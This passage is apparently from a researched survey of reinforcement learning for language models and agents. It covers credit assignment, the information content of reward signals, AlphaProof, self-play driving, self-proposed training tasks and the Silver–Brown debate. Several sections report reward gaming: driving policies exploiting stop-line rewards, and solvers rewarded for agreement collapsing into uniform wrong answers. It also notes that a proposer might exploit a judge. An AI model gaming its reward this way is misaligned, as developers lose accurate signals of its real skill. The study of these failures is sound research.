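Another 21 papers only partly matched the model, data and budget. The 42 papers are not a random sample, and an unreported figure doesn't mean a method fails. But readers can't tell how much of a gain came from luck without repeated runs, and some of it may have come from extra computation when budgets were unequal. Zhang therefore declines to rank the methods.

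The survey also found no paper that systematically compares finer credit assignment with more attempts using the same amount of compute. VinePPO comes closest, since it beat PPO in less time on the same hardware. But its published speed-ups are relative to PPO, which has to train a value network. GRPO doesn't train one, so it could use that time to generate more answers.

Zhang expects finer credit to become more worthwhile as tasks get longer. The earlier left-or-right example shows that this depends on how the credit is obtained. When only one of 64 decisions mattered, equal credit needed about 252 attempts before the signal was twice its standard error. Sampling nine continuations at every turn of a single attempt takes the equivalent of slightly more attempts than that. Both totals grow in proportion to the number of turns, so a longer task does not by itself favour either method.

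The comparison changes if a method samples at only a few turns, or if it adds a single scoring pass per attempt, as HCAPO does. It also changes if most turns are nearly automatic, because such turns add little noise when every turn gets equal credit. Finer credit is therefore most promising where it adds little computation, but there is little evidence so far about very long tasks. According to Zhang, researchers have evaluated the methods mostly on attempts of 5 to 30 turns, while software agents routinely take 50 to 100 or more.

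### How much can one verdict teach?

Better credit assignment uses the final result more effectively, but that result contains very little information. The philosopher Toby Ord, writing for the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, estimates that an hour of reinforcement learning gives a model between a thousandth and a millionth as much information as an hour of learning to predict text. Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, has made a similar argument.

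The software agent shows the scale of the difference. Choosing one token from a vocabulary of 100,000 takes at most 16.6 bits, so 131,000 tokens of ordinary training text could provide up to about 2.2 million bits. (Real text provides far fewer, because much of it is predictable.) An attempt of the same length provides at most one bit if the only feedback is pass or fail. *Bits per sample*, an essay on Dwarkesh Patel's site, separates the two causes:

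bits per unit of computing = samples per unit of computing × bits per sample

Long attempts reduce the first factor. The second is low when success is rare.

The methods in this section get around this limit in different ways. Each sampled continuation provides another verdict but uses more tokens. A language model acting as judge adds knowledge from its earlier training, so it can get more information from an attempt than the verdict alone contains. A critic mainly combines the results of many attempts, so each new attempt doesn't have to be interpreted from scratch.

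Ord, in *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, also examines benchmark results from OpenAI's reasoning models. He finds that matching the gain from 100 times as much computing per answer typically takes 10,000 times as much reinforcement learning. *How well does RL scale*, another version of the essay, extends the comparison to earlier training on text. Increasing that training 100-fold gives roughly the same gain as 1,000 times as much computing per answer. Reinforcement learning needs twice as many orders of magnitude as computing per answer, so matching that gain would take about 1,000,000 times as much reinforcement learning.

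Ord thinks that reinforcement learning improved models quickly at first because developers started with so little of it, and that further increases on this scale will soon be impractical. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden* agrees that using more computing per answer often seems more efficient than more reinforcement learning for tasks a model can already solve that way. But it describes the data on reinforcement learning as thin, and argues that the training has probably become much more efficient since the models in that data and can also make new tasks possible.

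Low information per attempt doesn't by itself explain slow scaling. If every bit took 10,000 times as much computing to get throughout training, the whole curve would shift towards more computing, but each tenfold increase would still bring the same gain. For the curve to be flatter, the information would have to become less useful, or harder to get, as training went on. This can happen when a model already solves most of its training problems.

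A small amount of information can still have a large effect. Checking whether DeepSeek-R1-Zero's training answers were correct provided at most 5.3 million bits, less than a megabyte, yet the model's accuracy on the AIME rose about fivefold.

METR's tentative estimate of an 11.3-hour time horizon for GPT-5.6 Sol suggests that agents can now complete some tasks that take a skilled person more than a working day. This counts against any claim that sparse rewards make such agents impossible. But Ord's argument is about how much computing reinforcement learning requires, and a time horizon doesn't show how much of the improvement came from reinforcement learning, a better base model, or more computing during the task. To test his argument, outsiders would need to know how much computing a developer used for each.

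One sign that slow verdicts do hold training back is that DeepSeek did little reinforcement learning on software engineering, where evaluation took too long.

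## Can self-play work outside games?

The methods behind self-play can work outside games if something else can replace the rules of the game. In formal mathematics, a proof checker does this exactly, and programs have solved competition problems that nearly all human contestants fail to solve. Driving programs have learned in simulated traffic controlled by copies of themselves, but the way they learn to drive doesn't always suit human traffic. Language models have also improved by setting themselves tasks, although this training can collapse when it includes faulty tasks.

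### AlphaProof: proving as a one-player game

Lean is a programming language for writing mathematical proofs that a computer can check. To build a proof, a user applies *tactics*, small programs that each carry out a step, such as splitting a goal into cases. After each tactic, Lean displays the known facts and the remaining goals. Lean's core program, the *kernel*, checks the finished proof, so a wrong proof can't pass unless the kernel has an error.

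*Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning* (Hubert, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) describes DeepMind's AlphaProof, which treats proving a theorem in Lean like a board game. The state is what Lean displays, an action is a tactic, and an episode ends when the program finds a proof or runs out of time. Like AlphaZero, AlphaProof has a network that suggests actions and estimates values, and a tree search that uses both. It loses 1 point for every tactic, so the value of a state is minus the number of tactics still needed to finish the proof.

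Some tactics split a goal into parts that all need a proof. AlphaProof then values the state by the part that needs the most steps. If one part needs 3 more steps and another needs 7, the value is −7, not −10. The search also gives priority to the part that looks hardest, because the whole proof fails if any part can't be proved. A split works much like an opponent's move in chess, where the search has to prepare for the worst reply.

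AlphaProof never has to commit to a move, because no real opponent is waiting for one. It can return to any earlier state, and it keeps extending a single search tree until it finds a complete proof. It then trains its network on the steps of successful proofs and discards the failed attempts.

By the strict definition, this isn't self-play, because AlphaProof doesn't play against copies of itself. But it keeps AlphaZero's cycle of search and learning.

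### Where the problems come from

Every game of Go starts from the same empty board, and self-play leads from there to all the other positions a program needs to learn. Mathematics has no such starting position, so AlphaProof needed a supply of problems. DeepMind had a version of Google's language model Gemini translate about 1 million problems from ordinary language into Lean. It translated each problem in several ways, producing about 80 million formal statements.

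Translation errors did little harm in training, because a mistranslated problem is still a precise statement that AlphaProof could try to prove or disprove.

AlphaProof had no equally strong opponent to keep the difficulty at the right level, so it used a scheduler to prioritise problems. The scheduler favoured problems that AlphaProof hadn't tried yet or had solved in only some of its recent attempts, and gave low priority to those it always or never solved. After a failure, the scheduler allowed a longer search on the next attempt.

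AlphaProof depended on human work much more than AlphaZero did. Its network first learned from about 300 billion tokens of code and mathematical text, then from 300,000 proof steps in Mathlib, a library of Lean proofs written by people. AlphaProof also needed problems to practice on, whereas AlphaZero could start every game from the same position. Experts translated about 2,500 problems into Lean by hand to train a model that translated others. Translating the problems took about 100,000 TPU-days, compared with about 80,000 for reinforcement learning.

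### Practising on variants of one problem

For the hardest problems, AlphaProof trains again after it is given the problem. Over repeated rounds, Gemini writes hundreds of thousands of variants, such as simpler cases, generalisations and possible intermediate steps. A copy of AlphaProof then trains on these variants and the original until it proves the original or runs out of time. This is close to the graded sequence of problems that Minsky recommended, built for a single problem.

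Hubert and colleagues tested the program on problems from school competitions (miniF2F), the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) and the Putnam, a competition for undergraduates. The IMO set left out geometry, which Mathlib didn't cover well enough:

| Average computing per problem | School competitions | Past IMO problems | Putnam |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search, 2 TPU-minutes | 96.3% | 33.2% | 27.9% |
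| Search, 12 TPU-hours | 97.7% | 43.7% | 39.4% |
| Training on variants, 50 TPU-days | 97.5% | 53.9% | 45.5% |
| Training on variants, 500 TPU-days | 99.6% | 58.3% | 56.1% |

Training on variants solved many problems that a long search had missed, but the result in the last row took 1,000 times as much computing as the 12-hour search. The experiment doesn't show what a search with the same amount of computing would have achieved.

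At the 2024 IMO, AlphaProof solved three of the five non-geometry problems, including one that only five human contestants solved. A separate program, AlphaGeometry 2, solved the geometry problem. Together they scored 28 of 42 points, one point below a gold medal. AlphaProof took two to three days for each solution, far longer than contestants have. People translated the problems into Lean. For problems that asked for an answer as well as a proof, Gemini proposed hundreds of possible answers. AlphaProof quickly disproved most of the wrong ones and then tried to prove the remaining ones.

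Both of the problems it failed to solve were in combinatorics, the mathematics of counting and arrangements. On the set of past IMO problems, it solved 75.7% in number theory but only 20.3% in combinatorics. The translator's success rate was also lower in combinatorics (33.3%) than in algebra (81.3%), so poorer practice problems may explain part of the gap.

Other programs have since done better. According to *Automated Conjecture Resolution with Formal Verification* (2026), Aristotle, which also uses Monte Carlo tree search, reached gold-medal level on the 2025 IMO problems. AxiomProver and Numina-Lean-Agent each solved all 12 problems of the 2025 Putnam. These systems differ in how they learn, so their success is better evidence for the value of an exact checker than for AlphaZero's training method.

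### Learning to drive among copies

A traffic simulator can detect collisions and missed destinations without endangering anyone, though it can't evaluate driving as exactly as Lean checks a proof. In 2025, Marco Cusumano-Towner and colleagues at Apple used a simulator called Gigaflow to train a driving policy entirely through self-play. Copies of that policy controlled every road user and covered about 1.6 billion simulated kilometres.

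The simulated drivers earned reward for reaching their destinations and lost it for collisions and other bad driving. The researchers varied the weights of these rewards from one driver to another, so the policy met both cautious and aggressive traffic. The policy trained without human driving data, but it beat earlier systems on the CARLA, nuPlan and Waymax benchmarks. The last two use recordings of real traffic.

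*TerraZero* (2026) points out that self-play provides an automatic curriculum here too. But Gigaflow used only artificial maps and the same physical model of movement for all road users. *SHRED* (2026) describes a system that gives cars, cyclists and pedestrians their own rewards, goals and ways of moving.

A bigger difficulty is that driving isn't a zero-sum game. Two cars at a junction both lose if they collide, and both benefit if they agree on who goes first. As in Hanabi and Diplomacy, copies of one policy can develop conventions that outsiders don't share. *SPACeR* (2025) describes this divergence from human behaviour as one of the main obstacles to using self-play on real roads. It rewards the policy for driving the way a separate model of human drivers would predict. This resembles the human-regularised training used in Diplomacy, and it reintroduces human data.

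*What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving* (2026) describes a later attempt to build on Gigaflow's ideas, which ran into several of these problems. The researchers trained policies on a map of Tartu, Estonia, where they eventually hope to use them. In specially constructed scenarios, the policies almost always turned from the correct lane and crossed junctions without collisions, but they did worse than Gigaflow's policy on CARLA and Waymax. The policies also exploited the reward at traffic-light stop lines, ignored stop signs and relied too much on other cars to cooperate.

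Self-play can encourage that last habit. A copy of the policy will brake to avoid a collision, because a collision would reduce its reward too. But a car replayed from a recording may continue along its old path, and a human driver may not be paying attention.

Self-play can also produce a teacher for other driving systems. In *Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving* (2026), a policy trained in the style of Gigaflow taught a network that had to drive from sensor data. The student drove, and the teacher supplied the correct action for each situation the student got into. When copies of the student controlled every car in the scene, each car provided training examples, and the examples covered more varied interactions.

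On HUGSIM, a simulator built from real driving scenes, this student scored 3.1 points higher than one that had practised alone and 14.6 points higher than one that had only imitated examples. Those examples rarely included the dangerous moments before an emergency stop. The results are encouraging, but they come from a simulator.

### Language models that set their own tasks

A language model has neither an opponent nor a simulator of everything people might ask it, but it can write its own practice problems. In *Absolute Zero* (2025), a single model plays two roles. As the *proposer* it writes tasks, and as the *solver* it answers them. The first system of this kind, the Absolute Zero Reasoner, uses short computer programs:

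1. The proposer writes a program and an input for it.
2. The computer runs the program and records the output, which makes the correct answer available.
3. The solver makes several attempts to work out the missing part. It may have to predict the output, find an input that leads to a given output, or write a program that fits a set of examples.
4. Reinforcement learning updates the model for both roles.

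If the system rewarded the proposer for every failure by the solver, the proposer would learn to write impossible tasks. If it rewarded every success, the tasks would become trivial. In either case, all the solver's attempts would get the same reward, and it would learn nothing from comparing them. The Absolute Zero Reasoner therefore uses this rule:

proposer's reward = 0 if the solver always or never succeeds; otherwise 1 − the solver's success rate

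For a task the solver tries eight times, this gives:

| Successful attempts | Proposer's reward | Average information per attempt |
|---|---|---|
| 0 of 8 | 0 | 0 bits |
| 1 of 8 | 0.875 | 0.54 bits |
| 4 of 8 | 0.5 | 1 bit |
| 7 of 8 | 0.125 | 0.54 bits |
| 8 of 8 | 0 | 0 bits |

The rule excludes both extremes, but it favours the hardest tasks the solver can still solve rather than the most informative ones. This may help keep the tasks challenging as the solver improves.

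The system's creators reported that it scored higher on average in coding and mathematics than similar models trained on tens of thousands of human-written examples, although it had practised only on code. The "zero" refers only to human-written practice tasks. The model had already learned from a vast amount of human text and code, so unlike AlphaZero, it didn't start from nothing.

*Towards Understanding Self-play for LLM Reasoning* (2025) examined the same system with models of 3 and 7 billion parameters. The proposed tasks became harder during training, as intended, but the model's choices also became less varied. This also happens in ordinary training on verifiable rewards, so having a model write its own tasks doesn't automatically prevent it.

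### Practising reasoning through games

Another approach is to keep the game and hope that the skills transfer. *SPIRAL* (2025) trained language models to play simple zero-sum games against themselves, including Kuhn poker, which uses only three cards. The models then did better on tests of mathematics and general reasoning, although they hadn't trained on such problems. *MARSHAL* (2025) used both competitive and cooperative games and calculated a separate advantage for each turn. It reported gains when several copies of the trained model worked together on reasoning problems.

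In these experiments, the rules still judge every game exactly and the opponent still improves, but the transfer is uncertain. Playing poker might teach a model to compare cases and estimate probabilities, skills that are useful in mathematics. Training might also make the model better at finishing its answers in the expected format. Earlier results with random and format rewards show that a language model's test scores can rise for reasons unrelated to the skill researchers meant to teach.

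### Why self-set training can collapse

In *Survive or Collapse*, Pu, Weng and colleagues (2026) tested whether collapse depends more on which tasks enter training or on how the answers are rewarded. They used a 4-billion-parameter model that wrote short Python programs and predicted their output. A *gate* admitted a task only if the program ran successfully and gave the same output twice. In some runs, they turned the gate off and admitted every task the system could read.

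They also compared two rewards for the solver. The first checked each answer against the program's actual output. The second was agreement, the share of the solver's 16 answers that matched the one being scored. If 4 answers are right and the other 12 are all different, each right answer gets a reward of 4/16 = 0.25 and each wrong one gets about 0.06. Agreement can therefore teach the model something without the correct answers. But if 10 answers share a mistake, each of them gets 0.625.

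The proposer earned more when the solver did badly, judged against either the true output or the output that the proposer itself claimed was correct. To check their results, the researchers repeated the experiment in a small artificial language whose programs always give one definite number:

| Gate | Proposer judged by | Solver judged by | Accuracy in Python | Accuracy in the small language |
|---|---|---|---|---|
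| Before training | – | – | about 14% | about 53% |
| On | Truth | Truth | 71% | 61% |
| On | Truth | Agreement | 67% | 63% |
| On | Own claim | Agreement | 67% | 60% |
| Off | Truth | Truth | 0.2% | 50% |
| Off | Own claim | Truth | 0.6% | 58% |
| Off | Truth | Agreement | 0.2% | 38% |
| Off | Own claim | Agreement | 0.7% | 18% |

In Python, every run with the gate succeeded, and every run without it collapsed. Solvers rewarded for agreement learned to give the same answer every time, whether or not it was right. Within about 200 steps, they were earning nearly the maximum reward with almost no correct answers. Once all the answers agreed, every advantage was zero, so the reward could no longer change the model.

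Solvers rewarded for correct answers failed for a different reason. Without the gate, the proposer wrote programs whose output depended on accidents such as random ordering, so there was no stable answer to learn. Such programs are impossible in the small language, and these solvers stayed close to their original accuracy there.

Pu and colleagues conclude that the gate matters more than the reward. Their Python results support this, but their results in the small language show that a truthful reward can prevent collapse if every task has a definite answer. The gate also gets its information from running the programs, so even a solver rewarded only for agreement depended on an outside check, which had already removed the faulty tasks.

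Without the gate, the solver rewarded for agreement unexpectedly collapsed faster in Python when the proposer was judged by the truth. The researchers suggest that this proposer wrote cleaner tasks, which made agreement easier. But the effect may not be general, because in the small language the run whose proposer was judged by the truth ended with 38% accuracy and the other run with 18%.

### A small leak and a shortage of tasks

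The researchers then kept the agreement reward and a proposer judged by its own claims, but let a fixed share of the faulty programs through the gate. With a 5% leak, the gap between agreement and real accuracy in training grew from 0.16 to 0.44, but accuracy on a separate test of the same kind fell only from 67.4% to 66.8%. Test accuracy was still 65.1% with a 20% leak, but dropped to 0.4% with a 40% leak.

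At a leak of 40%, the model still averaged 32.9% on a broader set of tests, slightly above its score before training. A developer who watched only this average could have missed the collapse in the skill the model was practising.

When the researchers trained with a strict gate for 150 steps and then allowed a 5% leak, accuracy at step 500 was 48.1%, compared with 68.6% for a strict gate throughout. This result is hard to reconcile with the 66.8% accuracy they reached by allowing the same leak from the start. Chance differences between runs may partly explain the discrepancy.

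Even with the strict gate, learning slowed after about 160 steps because the proposer contributed fewer new tasks, and it stopped after about 440. Late in training, under 1% of the proposals entered the pool, mainly because few were at a suitable difficulty for the solver. Unlike a Go opponent, which creates new problems just by playing, a proposer has to invent them. Pu and colleagues suggest adding outside tasks from time to time, which would make the system less self-sufficient.

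*When Does Exploration Prevent Collapse?* (2026) reports that a small language model, trained on 64 multiple-choice questions with a reward for agreeing with itself, mostly collapsed into giving the same letter for all of them. A strong enough bonus for varied answers could reverse this. With a related reward for matching the majority, a bonus that prevented collapse in a fresh model was sometimes too weak to reverse it in one that had already collapsed.

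### The Era of Experience

In *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), David Silver, who led the work on AlphaGo Zero, and Richard Sutton credit human data with giving language models their wide range of abilities. But they predict that a new generation of agents will become superhuman by learning mostly from their own experience. They expect the data from this experience to far outgrow human data, according to The Decoder's *Deepmind veteran David Silver raises $1B seed round*. These agents would keep learning for months or years and use *world models*, internal simulations that predict the results of their actions.

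Silver has since left DeepMind to pursue this idea at his own company, Ineffable Intelligence. Folha de Pernambuco's *Quem é David Silver, cientista por trás de nova aposta bilionária* reports that he compares human data to a fossil fuel that provided a remarkable shortcut, and systems that learn for themselves to a renewable source that never runs out.

The company raised $1.1 billion at a valuation of $5.1 billion, according to Welingelichte Kringen's *AI slaat verkeerde weg in, zegt toponderzoeker (en dit is zijn oplossing)*. Its investors include Nvidia, Google and a British state fund for AI. In June 2026, it chose Google Cloud to supply its computing (Stanciuc, 2026, *AlphaGo's David Silver puts his superintelligence bet on Google Cloud*). In September, *Ineffable Intelligence adds six "cofounders"* (Kahn, 2026) named the new hires, including Wojciech Czarnecki, the lead author of the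 spinning-top hypothesis. By early October, the company appeared not to have published any results.

### Who supplies the referee?

Noam Brown, who co-created the poker program Libratus and now works at OpenAI, doubts that self-play will carry over easily beyond games. In Latent Space's *Scaling Test Time Compute to Multi-Agent Civilizations*, he grants that the comparison with AlphaGo is tempting. AlphaGo and its successors went from learning from human games to search to pure self-play, and language models have already had versions of the first two stages.

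Brown argues that the comparison fails because Go is a two-player zero-sum game, where the equilibrium that self-play approaches is also what the designer wants. In mathematics, it isn't clear what the models should compete at. If one model wins by producing problems that another can't solve, it could produce multiplications of 30-digit numbers, which are hard but of little value as practice.

The Absolute Zero rule only partly answers this objection. If the solver got such a multiplication right once in eight attempts, the proposer would receive a reward of 0.875. The solver's success rate is an easy measure of a problem's difficulty, but assessing its usefulness requires another judge. Pu and colleagues describe a system by Luke Bailey and others that adds a judge to score each problem for relevance. The proposer might then learn to exploit that judge's mistakes.

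Silver and Sutton propose taking rewards from measurements of the world. An agent that helps someone get fit could learn from the person's heart rate, and a language tutor could learn from exam results. This would extend learning to tasks that no proof checker covers, but such measurements are proxies for the goal, like blood pressure in sepsis treatment.

Brown thinks some tasks don't need an exact check. He cites the success of Deep Research, an OpenAI tool that writes reports from online sources, even though the quality of a report isn't easy to verify. He also expects that many AI systems could achieve much more by cooperating and competing over a long time. But he disagrees that copying AlphaZero's method would be enough, because someone still has to decide what the systems should optimise.

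### Can simulators replace the real world?

Silver and Sutton both think AI should learn from experience, but they differ over where that experience should come from. Simulation is central to Silver's plan, while Sutton is more doubtful about simulators and synthetic data. In a talk that NUS News described in *Experience beats knowledge* (2025), Sutton showed a video of an infant crawling and examining toys. He argued that AI, like the infant, needs data that comes from experience and keeps changing.

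The disagreement is about simulators that people build in advance, since a world model can itself learn from real experience, as MuZero's did.

The examples so far support both views. Lean is exact, so AlphaProof lost nothing by learning inside it. A traffic simulator leaves out much of what human drivers do, and the policies trained for Tartu relied on cooperation that wasn't guaranteed elsewhere. But no real fleet of cars could safely gain 1.6 billion kilometres of experience by trial and error. Learning only from the real world avoids the simulator's mistakes but brings back slow results, physical danger and situations that nobody can replay.

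### Is human data a ceiling or a start?

Silver considers language models fundamentally limited because they build on human knowledge, according to The Decoder's *Google Deepmind pioneer David Silver departs to found AI startup*. AlphaZero, which trained without human games, is the best precedent for his view.

Brown draws a different lesson from the same history. In a later interview, The Transcript Desk's *A Single Number Doesn't Make Sense Anymore*, he says a large enough network could in principle learn everything from scratch through reinforcement learning, but he thinks this is unlikely and not worth pursuing for the foreseeable future. He recalls that researchers tried hard to remove human data between 2017 and 2021, but that this worked poorly in StarCraft and that learning from internet text then proved far more effective.

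The interviewer, Francois Chaubard, objected that a model trained only on a slow way of sorting lists would never discover a fast one. Brown agreed that it would probably get stuck, and said this is why training data should be varied. A model with any chance of producing the faster method may eventually do so, and the gain in speed is easy to check. In his view, human data makes such discoveries practical by directing the search towards promising ideas.

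Silver was a senior author of the AlphaProof paper, but the system fits Brown's account better than a plan to start from nothing. Its network first learned to imitate human proofs, and reinforcement learning then took it far beyond that level. But it worked within a fixed library of human concepts. Hubert and colleagues acknowledge that research mathematics also requires new concepts and a sense of which ones are interesting, and Lean can't check either.
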